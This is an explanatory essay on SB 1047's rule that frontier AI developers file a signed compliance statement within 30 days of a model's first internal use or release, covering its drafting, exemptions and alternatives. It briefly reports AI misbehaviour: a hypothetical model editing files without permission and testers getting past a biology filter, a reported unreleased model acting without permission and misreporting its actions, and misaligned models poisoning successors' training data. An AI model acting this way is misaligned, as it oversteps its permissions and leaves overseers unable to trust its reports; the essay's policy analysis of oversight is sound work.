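# Compliance statements triggered by the first use or release of a frontier AI model

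## What is a compliance statement, and where does this trigger come from?

A compliance statement is a document in which the developer of an AI model assesses the model's risks for a public authority and explains how the company checked that it was following the law. A senior officer signs it, so a named person is accountable for its contents. The laws and bills that call for such statements apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Section 22603(h) of the bill would have required a statement within 30 days of a model's first use for real work, even if that work happened entirely inside the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

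A filing deadline can be a fixed date, as with an income tax return, or it can depend on an event. Someone who buys a used car, for example, has to send papers to the motor vehicle office within a set number of days after the sale. The sale is the filing trigger, meaning the event that makes the filing due. A frontier model has no trigger date as obvious as the day of a car sale, because its developer runs it for one purpose or another from early in training until long after the public launch.

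### The stages of a model's life

The developer first trains the model by feeding it a huge quantity of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training on new data, for example to make the model better at following instructions.

In evaluation, the developer tests what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards work. Evaluation overlaps with training, because developers test half-trained versions, change them, and test again.

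Internal use starts when the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing software or analysing data, while nobody outside the company has access. Training the model, reasonably evaluating it, and complying with state or federal law do not count as internal use. SB 1047 exempts these purposes, so they do not trigger the filing.

Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, whether through a chat product, a paid API for other companies' software, or a download of the model's weights.

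First use is the earlier of the first internal use and the first release. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, tests it through February, lets its own engineers write code with it from March 1, and sells access from June 1. First use is March 1. A law that counts from first use rather than release starts counting three months earlier, at a time when people outside the company may not know the model exists.

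### Which models and developers SB 1047 covered

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, does things that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of similar severity.

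The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined two ways for a model to become "covered". The first was training with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million, which the developer estimated from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The second was fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

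These thresholds were high in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. If so, the legislature was writing rules for models that did not yet exist.

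The cost test was a late addition. Before June, a model also counted if its developer could expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, whatever it had cost. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, regarded the switch to a strict test of both computing power and cost as the change that severely weakened the bill. Training methods improve, so a later developer might reach the same capabilities with less computing power, and the new definition would no longer cover that model.

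The bill defined a "developer" as anyone who did the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one enough to create a new one. The definition included individuals and private organisations but excluded government bodies. A business that only bought access to a covered model, or fine-tuned it lightly, did not have to provide a statement.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies of a covered model, whether unmodified, modified, lightly fine-tuned or combined with other software. The Assembly committee found a loophole in the draft it reviewed, which exempted derivative models from most duties without requiring that someone other than the original developer own them. A company could therefore have trained a model, copied it unchanged to other machines, and treated the copy as exempt. In response, the committee wrote "covered model or covered model derivative" into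 the duties, and the phrase appears throughout the final bill, including in the clause on first use.

The committee was less sure about the line between light and heavy fine-tuning. Using leaked figures that it admitted might be unreliable, it put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the training data. A customer could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny amount of extra training, and the original developer would still be the one responsible for it. The committee had no better number and left it to a state office to revise the line from 2027.

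The final definition of a derivative also has a gap, which appears to be a drafting error. A fine-tuned copy counts only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a condition that was not in the committee's June text. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tunes for $1 million and does not combine with other software is neither a covered model nor a derivative.

### How the filing changed between drafts

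In its first months, the bill placed the central judgement about a model before training. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training a covered model (CalChamber, 2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on April 2, covers both that determination and annual certification reports to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

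By the California Legislature's draft of June 5, the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it by giving "reasonable assurance" that the planned model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. The developer certified the claim under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the remaining duties. If the claim turned out to be an honest mistake, the developer had 30 days from the end of training to report the error, and had to stop running the model until it complied.

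A developer without an exemption had to test the model after training and then send the Frontier Model Division a certification with the methods and results. The certification was due within 30 days after the start of the model's "commercial, public, or widespread use". (The same sentence of the bill also contains a 90-day limit, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-day one.) So the bill already required a filing triggered by use, in addition to the yearly one, though it was mainly for reporting test results.

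The exemption was dropped at the June 18 hearing. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that developers could not know what a model was capable of without training it, and could not train it until they knew. The second claim overstates the June 5 draft, in which the exemption was optional and a developer who did not claim it could still train a model after putting a list of protections in place. The first claim is right, and the Assembly committee accepted it, remarking that developers had to make the assessment before the model existed. The committee also reasoned that the whole bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

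Dropping the exemption moved the risk assessment from before training to after it, when there was a model to test. Developers still had duties before training, such as securing the model against theft and being able to shut it down. The committee's text required a certification of compliance within 30 days of the day the developer first made the model available for commercial or public use. It no longer included the word "widespread", and at this stage only release triggered the filing.

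The rest of the committee's text did not line up with that:

- The duty to assess the model applied before "using" it at all, or making it available.
- The ban on dangerous models applied to commercial or public use.
- The certification followed the first time the model became available to others.

In the final bill, all three attach to the same event, which is either making the model available or using it for a purpose "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Those words brought internal use into the filing trigger. They are missing from the committee's text of June 18 but appear in the version of August 22, which the California Legislature later set side by side with the final one. They were added in one of four rounds of amendments, dated June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. These documents don't show who added the words or why, because bill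 texts don't include explanations and the June analysis predates the change.

We can guess part of the reason from the June wording. If a developer must assess a model "before using" it, and testing the model counts as using it, the developer can never begin the assessment. This is the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22, one stage later. An exception for training and evaluation removes this problem.

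This explains the exempt purposes, but not why the filing requirement was extended from release to internal use. Wiener had promised the committee that he would keep tidying the bill's language without changing its overall effect, and the new trigger, which replaced three formulas with one, may have been part of that work. Or someone may have wanted to cover models that a company keeps for itself. The drafts are consistent with both explanations.

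The recipient also changed in August, when Wiener accepted significant amendments as the bill went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed the certifications every year and published a summary of its findings. Instead of submitting a sworn certification to the Division, developers would have submitted a signed "statement of compliance" to the state's Attorney General, who would also have enforced the law in court. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, to approve regulations and guidance, but developers would not have filed their statements with it.

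### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the amended text 30 to 9 the next day. The vote counts come from the entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had similarly noted while the bill was pending that Colorado's AI law set its scope by business sector or application, whereas SB 1047 used only the complexity of the model. Both of Newsom's objections concern who should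 file. He did not object to first use as the moment for filing, so the veto is not much evidence against the trigger.

Section 22603(h) never took effect, so no developer ever filed a statement under it and no court has had to decide what "not exclusively related to" means. Later laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, kept parts of the idea.

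## What exactly would SB 1047 have required at first use?

No court ever ruled on section 22603(h), so readers have to infer its meaning from its wording, the surrounding clauses and earlier drafts. The main rule, in paragraph (1), requires a developer to send the Attorney General a signed statement "no more than 30 days after" either of two events happens "for the first time". The events are using the model for anything outside the exempt purposes and making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". A derivative of the model can also trigger the filing.

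### The wording of the trigger

The sentence covers internal use without naming it, because every use counts unless its purpose relates exclusively to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A use with a mixed purpose therefore counts, such as testing a model by having it repair software that the company then sells. The bill sets no minimum number of users or hours, so one team using the model for real work for an afternoon would start the 30 days.

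Short summaries of the bill tended to omit this part of the trigger. A National Law Review summary counted the 30 days from "initial deployment", and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* described the duty as reporting the deployment of a new model. A developer that took "deployment" to mean the launch could have filed months late.

The rest of the trigger concerns release. Selling access to a single bank under a private contract counts as commercial use, even though the public never sees the model, and offering a free chat service counts as public use. The bill doesn't define "foreseeably public", and the phrase isn't in the Assembly committee's June text. In law, an outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected it, so the phrase probably covers limited releases that are likely to spread. If a company sends a model's weights to 150 academics who promise not to share them, one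 of them may well post the weights online, and the company can't take them back. On this reading, the 30 days start when the company sends out the weights, whether or not they leak.

It is harder to say whether SB 1047's requirements would have applied if a developer lent the model, privately and for free, to two or three trusted chemists. The loan is neither commercial nor public, and it is unclear whether a developer is "using" a model that it lets someone else use.

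The words "for the first time" come at the end of the sentence, so it is somewhat unclear whether they modify only release or internal use as well. If they modified only release, a developer would owe a new statement for each day of internal use, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. It is less clear whether a company that starts internal use in March and sells access in June would owe one statement or two, since June is also the first time it makes the model available. Paragraph (2) of the same subdivision suggests one, because it lifts the duty for a derivative once the developer has filed a statement for the original model, and an unmodified copy is a derivative. Customers in June would almost always be using a copy running on other machines, often combined with other software, so the March statement would normally cover it.

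SB 1047 would have exempted a derivative from the filing duty only if the company had already filed for the original model, so thezvi's reading that the duty does not apply to derivatives at all goes too far. If a company had not yet filed for the original, and its first real use was of a copy it had built into a coding tool, the copy would have triggered the filing.

Section 22603 does not apply where its requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract. It still applies to every use outside such a contract, even if a federal agency has already used the model.

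### Three duties around the same event

Subdivisions (b), (c) and (h) share this event but apply at different times.

Before first use, subdivision (b) requires the developer to assess whether the model is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer must record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It must keep these records for as long as the model is available commercially or publicly, plus five years. This retention period is hard to apply to a model that never leaves the company, because such a model is never made available. The developer must also take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people can trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend thought the tracing duty could have a particularly large effect, since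 a developer would have to keep data on what its model does.

Subdivision (c) forbids the developer from using or releasing the model if the risk of a critical harm is unreasonable. The developer may still use or release a model capable of such harm if safeguards reduce the risk enough. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This definition is nearly circular, but courts routinely apply such standards by looking at the circumstances of the case.

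The June 5 draft had a softer ban that required developers to "refrain" from starting to use a dangerous model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked the word up in Merriam-Webster, decided that it might mean only trying one's best, and replaced it with "shall not". The ban does not include the phrase "for the first time", so it applies to every non-exempt use and every release, however late. If later changes make the model dangerous, the developer has to stop, whether or not it owes a new statement.

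Subdivision (h) applies after first use. By the time it submits the statement, the developer has made its assessment, decided that the risk is acceptable, and perhaps used the model for 30 days. The statement therefore reports a decision that the developer has already made and that no official has to approve. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a state licensing regime for AI. A filing before first use would have given the state a chance to object, but it would also have looked much more like a licence.

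Under the committee's own June text, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model from 2028. The final bill instead has a yearly audit, starting in 2026, that is not tied to first use. A developer could therefore have started using a model for real work before anyone outside the company had examined it. The Attorney General would have learned of this only afterward, but would then have had an account of the decision, written close to the time the company made it, to compare with any later accident or audit.

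### What counts as a critical harm

All three duties depend on the definition of critical harm, which covers mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, and comparably grave harms. A developer would not have to mention anything outside that definition in the statement, such as a fraud that cost pensioners $50 million.

Harm doesn't count as critical if it comes from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger software system to which the model made no material contribution. The developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. Because that list includes "use", a model can cause a critical harm without ever leaving the company, and a statement filed after internal use has to cover that possibility.

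The exclusion for public information was originally much wider. Under the June 5 draft, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee noticed that the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could have stabbed them just as easily. It narrowed the exclusion to information, but then worried about dangerous information online that another advanced AI had written. The final text therefore counts information as public only if it is available from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

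### What the statement had to contain

Subdivision (f) lists the minimum contents. The developer must assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives may reasonably cause or enable, and give the outcome of the assessment it made before first use. Only the outcome is required because the final bill, unlike the June 5 draft, lets the company keep the detailed test records to itself. thezvi writes in a short summary that developers publish their test results, but the final text only requires them to record and keep the results. The Attorney General may ask for the full safety protocol and the full audit report, but the bill creates no similar right to the test records.

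The developer must also assess the risk that following its safety and security protocol will fail to prevent a critical harm. The protocol is the written plan that the developer adopts before training, and it sets out protections, a testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down. A developer could follow its protocol fully and still miss a danger that the tests don't look for. This assessment is probably the most revealing part of the statement, because the developer has to criticise its own plan.

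Finally, the statement must describe how the signing officer checked the company's compliance: what the officer read, what testing supported the statement, and how to contact any outsiders who helped confirm compliance. The Assembly committee added this requirement in June, replacing the Frontier Model Division's open-ended power to demand other useful information.

thezvi thought the annual statement, which has the same contents, would be easy to put together from work that developers already had to do, unless something risky was going on. That is fair for the harm assessment and the officer's checks, which mostly summarise existing records. Criticising the protocol takes new thought, since no other clause requires it at this stage.

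It is less clear who could have read the compliance statement. The bill exempted the safety protocol and the audit report from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state bodies, but the exemption did not mention the statement. Other exemptions in that act might have protected parts of it, though a developer could not have counted on that. A year later, in SB 53, the California Legislature expressly exempted developers' reports on the risks of internal use.

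### Who signs, and what the signature adds

The signatory must be the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer, such as the chief executive. The bill does not explain this choice, but a chief technology officer can understand the test results and usually has the authority to delay a launch, while a compliance manager may have neither the expertise nor the authority. The bill separately requires developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, so the signatory would often be someone above them.

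The signature covers compliance with all of section 22603, not just the statement's listed contents. By signing, the officer vouches that the company assessed the model before using it and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Because the statement must list the materials reviewed, an officer who read nothing has to admit it or lie. After an accident, the company could hardly claim that its leaders had known nothing about the risks. But the signature is not an independent check, because the officer works for the company and may want the launch more than anyone.

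While the bill still contained a penalty of perjury, some critics thought people could go to prison for signing such documents. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), this was wrong, because perjury in California requires wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false. Wiener also replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury.

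In August, a civil penalty for lying to the government replaced the criminal one, Fortune (2024) reported. Brookings expected this to make little difference, since perjury convictions are rare. That may underrate the effect on the person signing, who might read more carefully if they faced even a remote chance of prison.

The same round of amendments changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to prevent such risks (Los Angeles Times, 2024). For most of the duties, the officer would therefore have vouched for the company's conduct rather than for a guaranteed result.

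### A statement for an invented model

Suppose that a company called Fernley AI spends $240 million on computing power to train a model, Fernley-2, which is large enough to be a covered model. Its engineers start writing software with the model on March 1, and the company plans to sell access from June 1. Its statement is due by March 31 and might contain the following:

- With the safeguards off, Fernley-2 helped biologists on the test team through several steps in planning an attack that they could not work out with a search engine. Fernley concludes that the model could materially enable mass casualties. In cyber tests, the model broke into 14 of 40 practice networks but failed against a simulated power grid, so Fernley thinks $500 million of damage is unlikely. In 200 long coding tasks, it twice changed files that it had no permission to touch.
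- The safety protocol relies on a filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology, and testers got past it in 3 of 500 attempts. The filter does not run on the version that Fernley's engineers use. For now, the main protection is that only 300 named employees have access. Fernley adds that more skilled testers might find abilities that its own tests missed.
- The chief technology officer read the protocol, the test reports and the list of employees with access, and questioned the head of security. An outside laboratory repeated the biology tests, and the statement includes its contact details.

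The Attorney General would have learned all this two months before any customer could use Fernley-2. Fernley would not have to give the date of first use or say whether internal work or a release had triggered the filing, because the list of required contents includes neither. The statement would also describe the model as it was in March, with 300 users and no filter. Once Fernley sold access to millions of people, those 3 failures in 500 attempts would matter far more. If one statement covers both the internal use and the release, the Attorney General might not read how Fernley judged that risk until the next annual filing.

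## Which uses count as training, evaluation or legal compliance?

Training and testing do not put a model in outsiders' hands, so they need exemptions only if the law's trigger covers internal use as well as release. A developer runs a model constantly before it is finished. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts huge numbers of practice tasks, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Each attempt is a use of the model in the ordinary sense, and so is every test of a half-trained version. Without exemptions, the 30 days would start with the first of these runs after the model had passed SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds. Fernley AI, the invented company from the previous section, would have to file its compliance statement while Fernley-2 was still changing, and the statement would describe a version that no longer existed by the time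 the Attorney General read it.

SB 1047 exempts training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with state or federal law. The bill does not define any of these ordinary terms, so the scope of the exemption depends on how they are interpreted.

### What the words cover

SB 1047 exempts a use only if it is "exclusively" for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a use that also has another purpose is not exempt. SB 53 has an exception that depends on "primary purpose", which is easier on developers. The word "exclusively" matters most for the common practice of giving staff an unfinished model for their daily work and collecting their corrections as training data. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that this kind of use is both operational and part of development. It is not exempt under SB 1047, because the company wants the work as well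 as the data.

"Exclusively" applies to the purpose of a use, not its results. A valuable test result doesn't change why the developer ran the test. The exemption also requires only that the purpose be "related to" training or evaluation, so checking that the testing software works would qualify.

The word "reasonable" limits evaluation but not training. It is probably meant to stop a company from calling any use a test, such as a two-year "evaluation" in which all 5,000 employees use the model for whatever they like. Subdivision (b) helps identify a real evaluation, because developers have to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An evaluation should therefore have a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. "Reasonable" may also exclude reckless tests, such as letting a model attack real computer networks. On that reading, a badly designed test could itself count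 as the first use.

The hardest words to interpret are "of the covered model". The California Legislature's text first refers to a developer using "a covered model" and then exempts the training or evaluation of "the covered model", which most naturally means the same one. If a company uses model A to write code or produce data for model B, it is not training or evaluating A, so the exemption does not apply. Elsewhere in section 22603, the text refers explicitly to a different model when it requires the safety protocol to address the possibility that someone uses a model to "create another covered model". The reason for the exemption also supports this reading, because a developer has to run A to build and assess it but doesn't have to use A to develop B.

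"Of the covered model" reads more naturally as applying to both "the training" and "reasonable evaluation", because "the training" alone doesn't specify what is being trained. A developer could argue for a wider reading, since "related to" is a broad phrase and "of the covered model" might apply only to "reasonable evaluation". "The training" would then mean the training of AI models in general, and work on model B would be exempt research.

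The same-model reading is stronger, partly because the wider reading would exempt some of the riskiest internal work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a model that is compromised or misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could insert weaknesses into code or poison its successor's training data.

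It is weakest when B is built from A. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with enough computing power and money creates a new covered model. The company is still adjusting A's weights during that fine-tuning, so it could plausibly argue that any data A produces for the run is for A's own training. A company that built each new model from the previous one could make this argument every time.

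The exemption for legal compliance is oddly broad, because the law being complied with need not concern the model. Read literally, the exemption would let a company use an untested model to prepare its tax return. A court might limit it to laws about AI, but the text contains no such limit. The exemption is also too narrow because it leaves out foreign law. If the European AI Office demanded a test run, the developer would have to rely on the exemption for evaluation instead, which would usually cover it.

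### Hard cases

**Staff use of an unreleased model for company coding** counts as first use, because the company is getting real work from the model, unless the code serves that model's own training or testing. Charnock and colleagues quote a disclosure by OpenAI that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. That use was exempt if an early copy of a model helped to debug its own training, but not if one Codex model worked on the next.

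**A model grades its successor or generates data for it.** This use is not exempt, for the reasons above, though the model could grade its own practice answers or produce data for its own further training under the exemption. A company might well use the same grading system for both models, in which case the work on the successor starts the 30-day period.

Giving outside testers access to a model is exempt as long as they only test it. A testing laboratory under contract is not making commercial or public use of the model, even if the developer pays it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. That access alone would not have triggered a filing. Opening a model to thousands of strangers would trigger one, even if the company called it a "public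 test", because the public would be using the model.

Giving selected partners early access to a model triggers the compliance statement, even though the partners often send back useful feedback. The exemptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance apply to the developer's own use of the model, and the part of the clause about making a model commercially available has no similar exception. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 to "a limited set of organizations" first, with ordinary subscribers to follow over the coming days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

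A test that also yields useful work is exempt if the company would have run the same test without any interest in the output. Using the output later doesn't change that, since the model is no longer running. But a company that picks its test tasks from its engineers' to-do list probably wants the tasks done, in which case the use has a second purpose.

Running the model because a regulator demands it is exempt if the demand has legal force under state or federal law. If the company also sells the results to a customer, however, the purpose is no longer exclusively legal compliance. A run that a government institute requests, and that the company is free to refuse, isn't legal compliance, but it would nearly always be an evaluation.

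### Unreleased models at work in 2026

The bill was vetoed, so no one had to make a statement under it in 2026, but companies were using unreleased models in ways that show which uses would count as training, evaluation or legal compliance. OpenAI's work in mathematics includes most of these kinds of use.

In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten problems from First Proof, a challenge that experts designed to test whether AI can produce correct proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the experts already had solutions. The model's answers therefore had little value except as a measure of the model, so the run was plainly evaluation. In May, the company announced a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof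 while evaluating an unreleased model. If so, the disproof was a by-product of a test, and the run was exempt.

The work behind the ten results in that later announcement is harder to treat as exempt. The results came from Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's explanation that people turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. Searching for a proof tests a model's ability, but preparing a paper for publication looks more like ordinary work. Preparing the manuscripts would probably have been a first use, even if the search was not.

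On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems "during an internal evaluation" and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI was only testing its unreleased model when it generated the 722 mathematics manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded these evaluations after its existing mathematics benchmarks became too easy to measure progress, and that most results followed one fixed procedure. Nearly all came from a single agent (a copy of the model working on its own) answering a single prompt. Someone also has to read a proof to grade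 it, so even writing it up clearly could be part of the grading.

But grading doesn't require everything that OpenAI published. The manuscripts form 372 groups, which can include alternative proofs and further consequences as well as a main result, and a grader needs only one proof. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the collection as the start of "a new era of discovery". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that after publication the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If it used the model for those revisions, it was no longer just testing it.

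The original run on 4,000 problems could therefore count as an evaluation, but the project as a whole probably had more than one purpose, and a single additional purpose is enough to require a statement. OpenAI would then have owed that statement within 30 days, even though it has given no date for releasing the model.

The company's earlier attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, is harder still to defend as evaluation. It used a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. It is hard to believe that a company spending that much on one of the most famous problems in mathematics only wants to measure its model's abilities, although developers do have a reason to find out what a model can do with almost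 unlimited computing power.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to launch the model in October after safety tests in which it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Cancelling the launch would not have settled whether OpenAI owed a compliance statement under SB 1047. If the company keeps the model only to train and test it further, it owes no statement, and the bill sets no time limit on that. If its engineers write product code with the model, or use it to produce data for a successor, the 30-day period for submitting a statement begins.

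Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has an extremely high standard for models it ships to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Her remark does not cover the standard for models that only staff use, which a filing at first internal use would provide.

Two remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggest how much depends on the same-model reading. According to Kwon and Casper, he has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code and that its Claude model is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Both remarks are the company's own account of its work.

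If work on a successor counted as "training", much of this activity would be exempt. On the stronger reading, it is real work and would trigger a filing. But neither remark shows how much of the work unreleased models did, and a Claude model already on sale has had its first use. The same caution applies to the claim in InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that earlier models played a substantial role in training Astra.

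In a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic has written that its model Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". First use therefore came well before release, unless all of that use served Mythos's own training and testing, which seems unlikely.

### Would a strict line get in the way of research?

Kwon and Casper warn that such an exemption burdens legitimate research and may discourage useful experiments if it is too narrow, but lets companies relabel ordinary work as research if it is too wide. SB 1047's version is narrow enough to affect safety research. Suppose a team uses an unreleased model to look for flaws in the company's older models. This might make the older models safer, but it counts as first use because the team is neither training nor evaluating the unreleased model.

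The statement itself is a small burden, since the developer normally files once for each model and can start the research before filing. University researchers who only use someone else's model do not have to file one.

The objection is stronger against the duties that apply before first use. The same words determine when a developer must have assessed the model and put safeguards in place, so the safety team in the example would have to wait for that work to finish. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before wide internal use. A full assessment of critical harms would probably take longer, since it also has to cover weapons and cyberattacks.

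A company that plans to sell a model would have to do most of this work anyway, just later. Kwon and Casper similarly argue that internal use should trigger the requirements that developers already meet for comparable products. Their argument is less persuasive for a small experiment on a model that will never leave the company, where the assessment might cost more than the experiment. A short exemption for safety research on isolated computers would cover most such cases, but it would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

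### Tests that don't depend on purpose

One weakness of a purpose test is that the company knows why it ran the model and the regulator doesn't. Kwon and Casper set out two kinds of replacement. A functional test looks at what the model does inside the company, and a computing test measures how much the company runs it.

They suggest three functional signs:

- **The organisation relies on the model for consequential work.** This would catch a coding assistant even if the company called it an experiment. But reliance tends to grow slowly. Kwon and Casper themselves note that a model can move from experiment to routine use without any clear moment of change, and a 30-day deadline needs a date to count from.
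- **The model can reach sensitive systems.** Companies usually record when they give software permission to change code or launch training runs, so this sign would often come with a date. It would miss a model that has no such access but gives staff dangerous advice. It could also catch a well-run security test in which the developer grants access on purpose.
- **The model runs with reduced safeguards.** Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which they design to comply with any request, for internal research. Testers need such versions too, because filters can hide what a model is able to do. Without an exemption for evaluation, this sign would bring back the original problem of the first test run starting the clock.

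These signs reflect the actual risk more closely than purpose does. However, the regulator still depends mainly on the company's own account, and each sign leaves room for argument about words such as "consequential" and "sensitive".

A computing test would make the statement due once the developer had used a fixed total amount of computing on inference (running the model, as opposed to training it), whatever the purpose. Kwon and Casper think this test would be harder to game. It would also limit how long a company could run a powerful model, and expose it to theft, before meeting its safety duties.

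The drawback is that the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI estimated that finding its ten Astra results cost roughly $2,000, based on what it charges for another of its models, whereas the Navier–Stokes attempt reportedly cost millions. The Navier–Stokes work would exceed a $100,000 ceiling and the ten results would not, although neither project was obviously dangerous. A conversation that helped someone plan a biological attack might cost a few dollars.

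Reinforcement learning also complicates the ceiling, because it consists largely of running the model. If the ceiling includes those runs, the developer might have to file its compliance statement halfway through training. If it excludes them, someone has to decide which runs were training, so the rule again depends on the purpose of each run.

A ceiling might work better as a backstop to the purpose test. Exempt uses would stay exempt until the model had used a set amount of computing outside training, and then the developer would have to file regardless of its reasons. This would end the exemption for the two-year "evaluation" without anyone having to prove the developer's intent. The regulator would still need reliable records of how much the developer had run the model and which runs were part of training.

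## Why tie the filing to first use rather than to training or to the calendar?

The exemptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance matter only because SB 1047 tied the filing to use. A legislature could avoid having to ask what a model is being used for by making the compliance statement due when training starts, when a test reveals a dangerous ability, or on a fixed date every year. Any of these would serve the filing's basic aim of getting safety information from developers to policymakers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers have much of the safety-critical information about their models. Policymakers who receive it can write better-targeted rules. The triggers differ in how much the developer knows when it files and how much harm the model could already have done by then.

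### The case for first use

A model is finished enough to assess by the time it is first used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model's capabilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training, and that some may not be settled until training ends. SB 1047's drafts also moved toward later testing. One of the August amendments listed by thezvi required specific tests before deployment instead of before training.

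Many more people and machines are also about to gain access to the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and to keep a growing number to themselves, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. A filing tied to release would never fall due for a system that is never released.

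Letting 300 engineers use a new model is also a decision that a senior officer can sign for. At the start of training, the same officer could vouch only for a plan. Some companies may gradually start using a model internally without anyone deciding to, but a filing duty gives them a reason to stop and decide. Stix and colleagues would go further and have companies share a system card (a document on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) before internal use begins.

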